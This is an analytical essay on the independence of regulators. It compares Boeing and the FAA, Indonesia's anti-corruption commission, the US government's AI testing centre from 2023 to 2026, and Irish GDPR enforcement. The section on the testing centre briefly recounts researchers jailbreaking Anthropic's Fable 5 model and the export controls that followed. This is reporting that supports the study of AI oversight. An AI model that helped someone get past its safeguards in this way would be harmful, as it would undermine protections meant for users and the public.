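AI developers have much the same advantage over regulators that Boeing had, because they know their models best and run many of the safety tests themselves. Even if a law required developers to run certain tests and submit the results, they could still withhold an alarming result from a test the law didn't cover, just as no rule obliged Boeing to report the alarming result of its 2012 simulator trial. Developers also change their models after testing them, as Boeing changed MCAS in 2016, so the law would have to specify which changes require a new test.

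Many proposals rely on outside auditors instead. An auditor is more independent than a Boeing designee, because no single developer controls its staff's pay and promotion. But if the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, the auditor has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed would have a similar reason. The FAA's older system suggests that who pays examiners may matter less than who appoints them and whom they can talk to. Manufacturers paid many of the designees then too, but the FAA chose them and spoke to them directly.

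AI regulators may also find it harder to discover that self-testing has failed. Investigators connected both MAX crashes to MCAS within months, because a crash is obvious and airliners carry flight recorders. If a model helped someone plan a cyberattack, the victim might never learn that a model was involved, and nobody would recheck the developer's tests.

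## Indonesia's anti-corruption commission

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees for much of its work. Indonesia's parliament tried to avoid that kind of dependence in 2002, when it created the Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK, from its Indonesian initials). The KPK had its own investigators and prosecutors, and over the next 17 years it sent ministers, judges, party leaders and a speaker of parliament to prison. In September 2019, while many legislators were under investigation, parliament rewrote the KPK's statute in less than two weeks.

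### What the 2002 law gave the KPK

Indonesia had tried such agencies before. The Jakarta Post's *Independence is all that the KPK needs to perform* (2020) reports nine since 1959 and attributes their short lives or poor results to a lack of independence. The preamble of the KPK's founding law, the Republic of Indonesia's *Commission for the Eradication of Criminal Acts of Corruption* (2002), states that the agencies then handling corruption cases were not working effectively.

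The law therefore let the KPK work without the police and the public prosecutors. It hired and dismissed its own investigators, and police officers who joined it gave up their police duties while they worked there. It could tap phones and seize evidence without a judge's permission. If the police or prosecutors were stalling a case or shielding a suspect, the KPK could take the case, and the original agency had to hand over the files within 14 working days. A special court heard its prosecutions. Three of the five judges on each panel came from outside the career judiciary, and the panel had 90 working days to reach a verdict.

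The KPK could not drop a case once it had formally named a suspect. Indonesia at Melbourne's *Amendments spell disaster for the KPK* explains this rule as a response to the Suharto dictatorship, when police and prosecutors often dropped cases for bribes.

Politicians kept some formal power over the KPK. The president proposed ten candidates for the five commissioner seats, and parliament chose among them. Parliament also approved the KPK's budget and could amend its statute. The president had to suspend any commissioner who became a criminal suspect, so the police could force a suspension by opening a case.

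By 2019 the KPK had lost only one of more than 500 prosecutions, according to Indonesia at Melbourne. That record doesn't show whether it chose the right cases, but its defendants included senior officials, among them a police general, Djoko Susilo, and a deputy governor of the central bank whose daughter had married President Yudhoyono's son. The chief justice of the Constitutional Court received a life sentence in 2014 for taking bribes. Setya Novanto, the speaker of parliament and chairman of the Golkar party, received 15 years in 2018 for his part in a huge fraud involving national identity cards.

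### Conflicts with the police

In 2009 the KPK tapped the phone of Susno Duadji, who ran the police's criminal investigation agency. Susno compared the commission to a gecko challenging a crocodile. The police then named two of the commission's deputy chairmen as suspects and later arrested them. The chairman was already facing a murder charge, so only two of the five commissioners remained at work. That November the Constitutional Court played KPK recordings in which a businessman and officials discussed how to frame the two deputies. Crowds demonstrated, and more than a million people joined a Facebook group supporting the pair. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Susno resigned.

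The pattern repeated in 2012, when the KPK was investigating Djoko Susilo for fraud. Police officers came to its headquarters to arrest the lead investigator, Novel Baswedan, over a shooting eight years earlier. Supporters gathered to protect the building, and Yudhoyono told the police to leave the fraud case to the KPK.

Protests achieved less in 2015. The KPK had named Budi Gunawan, President Joko Widodo's choice for police chief, as a suspect, and the police responded by opening criminal cases against the KPK's chairman and a deputy. Widodo withdrew the nomination, but he also suspended both commissioners, and neither returned to the KPK.

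In April 2017 two men on a motorcycle threw acid in Novel's face as he walked home from dawn prayers, blinding him in one eye. He was leading the identity card investigation at the time. In 2020 a court convicted two serving police officers and sentenced one to two years and the other to 18 months. Novel suspected that somebody more senior had ordered the attack, but no court has established this.

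### The 2019 law

Parliament had tried to curb the KPK since at least 2011, according to RSIS (2019), a research school in Singapore. Parliament succeeded between 5 and 17 September 2019. Tempo's *KPK Law Revision Officially Ratified by House Members* (2019) reports that the head of parliament's legislation board said it was impossible to wait for the KPK's leaders.

The House approved the bill by voice vote, so nobody can check how each member voted. Coconuts' *Parliament ratifies controversial revisions to law governing Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission* lists seven party groups that supported it without objection: PDI-P (Widodo's party), Golkar, Nasdem, Hanura, PPP, PKB and PAN. All but PAN belonged to the governing coalition. Two opposition parties, PKS and Gerindra, objected to several provisions. Only 107 members were in the chamber, fewer than the 281 needed for a quorum,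 but the deputy speaker claimed that 289 had taken part, some through messaging apps.

The KPK had by then named 23 sitting members as suspects, according to a news report republished by the Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2019). The new law changed most of the features that had allowed the commission to pursue them, though the Constitutional Court later reversed one important change.

| Feature | 2002 law | 2019 law | After the court's 2021 ruling |
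|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Outside any branch | Executive branch | Unchanged |
| Staff | Appointed on the KPK's own terms | Civil servants | Unchanged |
| Wiretaps | No outside permission | Written permission from a supervisory board | Notice to the board within 14 working days |
| Dropping a case | Forbidden | Allowed after two years | Allowed two years after the formal notice of investigation |
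| Internal oversight | Advisers chosen by the KPK | Five-member board chosen by the president | Board keeps its other powers |

The harsher first draft would have given parliament the final say over the board's members and required every investigator to come from the police.

### Why success provoked a backlash

Legislators can change the statute that gives an agency the power to prosecute them. Each conviction makes the danger more real to those the agency has not yet caught, so their reason to weaken it grows as it succeeds. The 23 suspects were only about 4 percent of the 560 members, but the danger was much greater for members who took bribes, which may help explain the vote. If a quarter of the members did so, for example, the KPK had already caught about one in six of them. Party leaders also had reason to worry about the next investigation, since Golkar had already lost its chairman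 to one.

This explanation is based on motive and timing, since no member admitted to voting out of fear. Coalition discipline probably won some votes, and some members may have believed the official case for the law. Fear of prosecution also explains Widodo's consent less well, because the KPK had not accused him of anything. Even so, self-protection explains what the law targeted better than a general wish for tidier administration does. The KPK often relied on wiretaps more than on any other evidence, and the law made it get permission for them from a board that could refuse without giving a reason.

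An AI regulator would seldom threaten legislators with prison, so companies that wanted to weaken it would first have to persuade politicians who had little personally at stake. The KPK's experience is more relevant to proposals for an agency that would investigate a government's own use of AI, such as in policing or surveillance, because the agency could embarrass the people who control its powers and budget.

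### Why public protest failed in 2019

Success had also made the KPK popular, which made attacking it politically risky. In the earlier conflicts the attackers were mostly police officers, who answered to the president, so protesters could succeed by persuading him alone to restrain the police. In 2019 the president and a large majority in parliament agreed on the change, and only the Constitutional Court could stop them.

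The law's supporters also benefited from passing it quickly. The largest student protests began on 23 September, six days after the vote. They persuaded parliament to postpone a new criminal code and several other bills, but the KPK law had already passed. The outgoing parliament was in its last weeks, and Widodo had just won the second of the two terms the constitution allows. He could have suspended the law by emergency decree, as Yudhoyono had done with a law on local elections in 2014, but chose not to.

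The KPK was still popular with the public. In an October 2019 survey by the newspaper Kompas, 76.5 percent of respondents viewed it favourably, only slightly fewer than in March, according to a study for the anti-corruption group Transparency International Indonesia (Nicola and Rohman 2023). But this time its supporters had no ally with the formal power to block the change.

### The civics test

Until 2019 the KPK appointed its own employees. To become civil servants, they had to requalify for their jobs, and the KPK's leaders decided that this required a test of loyalty to the state ideology, Pancasila. According to Transparency International's *Dismissals following controversial civics test further weaken Indonesia’s anti-corruption agency KPK*, more than a thousand people passed in 2021 and 75 failed. The leaders offered 24 of those who failed further training and said that the other 51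 had done too badly to be retrained. Tempo's *Today, 57 KPK Employees Officially Fired* (2021) reported that the KPK dismissed 57 people on 30 September.

Novel failed the test, as did some of the KPK's "most high-profile and decorated personnel", according to the Lowy Institute's *Hobbling Indonesia's anti-corruption body*. The national Ombudsman found serious maladministration in how officials had arranged the test. The human rights commission described "baseless stigmatization" of employees, according to The Jakarta Post's *Komnas HAM finds KPK civics test marred by rights violations* (2021). The KPK defended the exam. In October 2025 former employees were still asking an information tribunal to release their results, as VOI's *Former KPK Employee Urges BKN To Open TWK Results At KIP Trial* reports.

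Changing the employment status of an agency's staff is a convenient way to control the agency, because its leaders can then remove people without accusing them of misconduct. Removing even a few can do great damage, since only a handful of staff may have the knowledge needed for a complicated investigation. AI regulators would also depend on a few specialists, and staff have already been removed from the US government's AI testing centre.

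### The case for more oversight

Defenders of the 2019 law argued that the KPK had too much unsupervised power. Widodo said that the president, the Supreme Court and parliament all supervise one another, and that a supervisory board would apply the same principle to the KPK, according to the Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia (2019). The law's official explanation cited ethical violations by KPK staff, poor coordination with other agencies and overlapping powers. Antara News reported that the law minister, Yasonna Laoly, said the law was meant to make the commission more effective.

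Part of this argument is sound. Few democracies would let an agency tap phones without outside approval, and the ban on dropping cases could leave an innocent person under suspicion for years. The KPK's near-perfect conviction rate does not resolve these concerns, because it leaves out people whom investigators monitored but never charged.

Parliament's solution was much weaker than its case for reform. The law let a board chosen by the president decide whether to approve wiretaps, with no criteria and no firm deadline, when it could have given the decision to a judge applying published criteria. Parliament's concern about ethics is also hard to reconcile with its choice of KPK chairman. Days before the vote on the law, it had picked Firli Bahuri, a police general accused of "gross ethical violations" while he was the KPK's head of enforcement (The Jakarta Post, *KPK bill passed into law*,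 2019).

Indonesia's Constitutional Court accepted part of each side's case in May 2021. According to the court's *Supervisory Board Cannot Interfere with KPK’s Judicial Authority* (2021), the judges agreed that wiretapping needs strict supervision but held that a board outside law enforcement could not veto it. They found that moving the KPK to the executive branch did not threaten its independence, because it still answered to the public and merely reported to the president. On civil servant status, they considered whether two bodies could supervise the same staff. The civics test soon raised the separate problem of who would decide which staff could stay.

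The board was useful once, in December 2023, when it found Firli guilty of serious ethical violations and told him to resign. The police had already named him as a suspect in an extortion case.

### The KPK's record since 2019

Enforcement fell sharply at first. According to Indonesia Corruption Watch, a campaign group cited by Nicola and Rohman, the KPK handled 62 cases with 155 suspects in 2019, 15 cases with 75 suspects in 2020, and 32 cases with 115 suspects in 2021. The pandemic disrupted investigations in those years, so the law was not the only cause of the decline.

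Nicola and Rohman also compared the KPK's performance in 2019 and 2023 on 50 indicators. Its enforcement score fell from 83 to 61 percent and its independence score from 83 to 28 percent. The fall in independence partly reflects the legal changes themselves, so it is weak evidence of their effects. In a separate poll in December 2023, only 47.5 percent of respondents viewed the KPK favourably, though Firli's disgrace must have lowered that figure.

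The KPK arrested two serving cabinet ministers in late 2020, and courts convicted both. Nicola and Rohman argue that the KPK's position under the president makes cases against the political elite difficult, but these arrests show that such cases were still possible, at least before the civics test.

Indonesia's score on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, where 100 means very clean, fell from 40 in 2019 to 34 in 2022. It rose to 37 in 2024 but fell back to 34 in the *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), which placed the country 109th of 182. The index measures how corrupt the whole public sector seems to experts and businesspeople, so it cannot isolate the effect of one law. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia slips in corruption index in Prabowo's first year* (2026) attributes the latest fall partly to declining freedom of expression and a weaker judiciary.

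### Prabowo's presidency and the rulings of 2026

Prabowo Subianto, whose Gerindra party had objected to parts of the 2019 law, became president in October 2024. The KPK's annual report for 2025 lists the arrest of the governor of Riau province, raids on several district heads, and the detention of Hasto Kristiyanto, the secretary-general of PDI-P. A court convicted Hasto of bribery in July 2025, but Prabowo granted him an amnesty about a week later, with parliament's approval. A president can therefore cancel the result of a KPK case without interfering with the agency itself.

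In March 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a petition to limit the KPK to a narrower list of offences. The petitioners objected to the KPK treating obstruction of an investigation as a corruption offence. The judges left such choices to lawmakers, according to the court's *KPK Law Clearly Defines Limits of KPK’s Authority* (2026). In another case that year, citizens complained that serving police officers could lead the KPK without leaving the force. VOI's *MK Decides KPK Leadership is Enough to be Inactive* reports that the court ruled commissioners need only become inactive in their previous profession. A commissioner who expects to return to the police has a reason not to offend its leaders. The 2002 law was meant to prevent this kind of dependence.

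Prabowo called for stronger oversight bodies in June 2026, and the KPK began to review what it needed. But by October his government was considering changes to the separate law that defines corruption. Lai (2026), in *Government weighs changing corruption law to boost investment climate*, reports that ministers wanted to give investors more certainty by clarifying what counts as a financial loss to the state. They also cited the UN convention against corruption, and parliament's law commission supported a revision.

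Defining corruption offences more clearly could protect officials who make honest business mistakes. But The Jakarta Post's *Graft reform at a crossroads* (2026) warns that without strict safeguards, corrupt elites could escape by presenting their conduct as business judgment. Narrowing the offence would also reduce the number of people the KPK can prosecute, without another public fight over the KPK's own statute.

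## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

No law establishes the US government's AI testing centre, so two administrations have been able to found it, rename it twice and change its work without a vote in Congress. Indonesian legislators, by contrast, had to pass a law before they could put the KPK under the executive. In 2026 the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its results, and its staff were reportedly asked to answer informally to the White House. That June the government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and the centre seems to have had little say in the decision.

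### What the centre tests

President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. The next month, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at his direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards laboratory. Its evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). American developers give them access to models under voluntary agreements and receive comments on the results. The centre also tests foreign models. It has published two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found serious security flaws in some of them.

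Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither developers nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to the centre. No statute lists its duties, although some members of Congress want to pass one. A commerce secretary can therefore drop part of its work, and a president can give that work to somebody else. With almost no formal power, the centre has had to rely on its expertise, developers' goodwill and its freedom to publish its findings.

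The centre also has little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and a government loan raised the total to about $15 million in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the American centre found. This comparison may be unfair, because the centre may have told developers about flaws that they did not publish. The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, so a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the American centre's weakness.

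### A new government keeps the institute

The institute's neutrality was disputed almost from the start. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Its anonymous sources said the employees feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. The Commerce Department appointed Christiano the following month.

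President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This undercut a proposed rule that would have made developers report their largest training runs, but it did not abolish the institute. The Commerce Department chose to keep it, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI secure.

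This was a mild case of the successor problem, because the new government changed the institute's public purpose but kept much of its expertise. Christiano was still the institute's head of AI safety in July 2026, and two anonymous sources told Transformer that its testing had continued much as before.

### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a science official from the first Trump administration. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, however, the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

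On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access, as Cameron (2026) describes in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

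Trump gave much of the new work to other agencies. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They would also decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

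A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing evaluations while they put the order into effect. Its unnamed sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, and that some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work the centre already did. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which did not explain the halt.

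There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, but the centre could have left out such details and published the rest. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supported the NSA's involvement, argued in his letter of 26 June that the centre's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked officials to let the centre publish as much as possible.

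Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed that he was leaving but gave no reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The White House finished the framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore could not compare the government's conduct with its own rules.

### The September accord and the move towards the White House

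On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

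Two reports that autumn, both relying on anonymous officials, described a change in who directed the centre. On 12 October the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a senior Commerce official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre.

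The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported critics' fears that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

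Neither article describes officials altering a finding. But informal supervision would make an alteration harder to trace, because Congress and the public would not know which official was responsible. Because publication has halted, they also cannot compare what the evaluators wrote with what officials later said.

### Amazon's warning about Fable

The government's most forceful action on AI that year began with a company's tests. In April Anthropic had introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it first to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more, so they could fix their own systems.

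Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign. According to the Washington Post, Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public on 9 June.

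Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They reported it to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. The table combines the accounts in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

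| When (Eastern Time) | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else, then described it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary | Two anonymous sources familiar with Amazon |
| Thursday evening and Friday morning | Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials | Axios, without named sources |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable | An anonymous official |
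| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos | An anonymous source at Anthropic |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter imposing export controls arrived | Anthropic, on the record |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic took both models offline | News reports; Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before suggested Fable was a security threat. People close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the launch in advance. One said the officials had approved it, while another said only that they had not objected.

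Lutnick's letter required an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off access for everybody, including Americans.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave reasons for the controls. In the letter, seen by Reuters, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. According to Business Recorder, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused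 to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

An anonymous official justified singling out Anthropic by telling Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. The official said any model that did would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

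In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's work, according to S&P Global (2026).

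Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's account, which rests partly on anonymous sources. The centre appears to have tested the model days before the takedown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the centre's evaluations seem to have had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Sacks, several business leaders and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The government has published no assessment that would show which account is right.

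Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted largely of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Anthropic added that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

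Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but some outsiders agreed with the company. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions.

The remedy also fitted the problem poorly. If a jailbreak made Fable dangerous, American criminals could misuse it too, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. The most likely reason is that export law was the quickest tool available, but the department still had to stretch it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely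 was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities. They also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 law's consultation and public notice process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that letters of this kind did not need formal approval from other departments.

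### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and warned that some routine coding requests would go to an older model. Fox Business reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export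 restrictions* that Anthropic promised the government access to models before release.

The episode made the June order's "voluntary" process less voluntary in practice. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. Adam Thierer, a free-market technology analyst, said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that vetting was "not voluntary at all". The government had gained much of the power of a licensing agency without the published criteria, deadlines or appeals that a licensing law normally contains.

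### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in February 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label no American business had received before. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

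Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

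Both rulings can be in force at once because the designations rest on different laws. The government's motive remains in dispute, since it could have acted to punish even if the security risk was real. Its conduct also weakens its case. Axios reported in April that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, despite the designation.

### Territory, industry influence, hostility or security

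A struggle over jurisdiction best explains what happened to the centre. The June order gave similar work to other agencies, and Cairncross, who reportedly helped stop the centre's publications, was later to supervise its senior staff. Anonymous sources told Axios that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokeswoman said on the record that the two were working closely together, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

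Lutnick reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run the centre. If he did, the Commerce Department willingly gave up some of its control over the centre, which fits this explanation badly. The White House's complaint about coordination could also be sincere, since several offices were handling the same models.

Industry influence is clearest in the September accord, which left companies to police themselves, but it explains the centre's decline less well. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger centre, and Anthropic wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe models. Companies may ask for something else in private, but no available evidence shows that any company asked officials to stop the centre from publishing.

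If the anonymous accounts are right, Amazon influenced the decision on Fable. This was probably not capture, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the takedown. Jassy also reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's most advanced models. The other companies that called officials might have had competitive motives, but their names are not public.

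Political hostility fits the removal of Burns and the supply-chain designation, and the California ruling is the strongest evidence for it. It may also help explain the 90-minute deadline. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture months earlier, and Thierer thought the administration's priority was now "taking down Anthropic". But the government also approved the company's list of 111 organisations in the spring and lifted the export controls after 18 days, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted only to hurt Anthropic.

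Real security concerns explain why officials intervened at all. Anthropic itself said Mythos had unusual hacking abilities, and the NSA was reportedly worried before Amazon called. The government was also cautious with OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

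Officials treated the two companies differently, however, asking OpenAI to limit a model before its public launch but imposing legal controls on Anthropic after Fable was on sale. Hostility could explain the difference, but so could timing or Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw the model. Comparable tests of Fable and GPT-5.6 would at least show whether the models posed similar risks. The testing centre is the obvious body to publish them, but three days before the letter to Anthropic, officials had told it to stop publishing.

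## The European Union's AI Act and the precedent of its data protection law

The European Union (EU) AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, creates legal powers over AI developers that the American testing centre lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and fine their developers.

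The EU already knew from its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that the effect of a strict law could depend heavily on who enforced it. The GDPR, which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018, left most cases against the largest technology companies to Ireland, a small country with a strong interest in hosting those companies.

### How Ireland came to regulate the largest technology companies

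The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" so that a company serving the whole EU does not face a separate investigation in every member state. Under *Article 56 Competence of the lead supervisory authority* (2016), the regulator in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft have headquarters in Ireland, according to Echo Live's *Majority of data watchdog’s GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled, report finds*, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases against them.

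A disputed case goes through four steps:

1. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned.
2. Those regulators may object, but must give relevant reasons.
3. If they and the lead regulator cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a vote.
4. The lead regulator issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

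The other regulators can therefore make a lenient decision stricter. But outside an emergency procedure, they can object only once the lead regulator has issued a draft, so they can do little if it is slow to issue one.

### The WhatsApp fine

In December 2018 the DPC began investigating whether WhatsApp, owned by Meta (then Facebook), told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The case also covered people who had never used WhatsApp but whose phone numbers were in a user's contacts. Two years later the DPC sent the other regulators a draft decision proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight of them objected to parts of the draft.

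EDPB (2021) records the dispute over the size of the WhatsApp fine. German regulators called the fine "hardly noticeable" and said Facebook could absorb several like it before its profitability fell by even one percentage point. They feared other companies would conclude that even total disregard for the law would cost them little. The case concerned about 326 million users and 125 million non-users. Germany and Hungary both wanted a fine much closer to the legal maximum of 4 percent of annual worldwide turnover, and Hungary also argued that WhatsApp had deliberately withheld the information.

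The DPC replied that turnover determined the maximum fine but should have less influence on the actual fine set within that limit. It said that no rule required a regulator to consider a company's profit margins and that the evidence did not meet the high threshold for calling the breach intentional. It also worried about defending some of the proposed findings in the Irish courts.

In July 2021 the European Data Protection Board ordered Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to reassess and increase its proposed fine against WhatsApp. The DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* set the fine at €225 million, 4.5 times the top of the DPC's original range. Not all of the increase reflects Irish leniency, because the Board had also found breaches that the DPC's draft did not include.

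WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2022 without considering whether the company had broken the law. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that WhatsApp had the right to bring the challenge and sent the case back to the General Court, which still had to decide the main question more than seven years after the investigation began.

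### Slow cases and large fines

Critics complained first about delay and later about low fines. Ireland's Data Protection Commission sent the European Data Protection Board only four draft decisions in the GDPR's first three years, and 98 percent of its major cases remained unresolved, according to a report that TechCentral.ie summarises.

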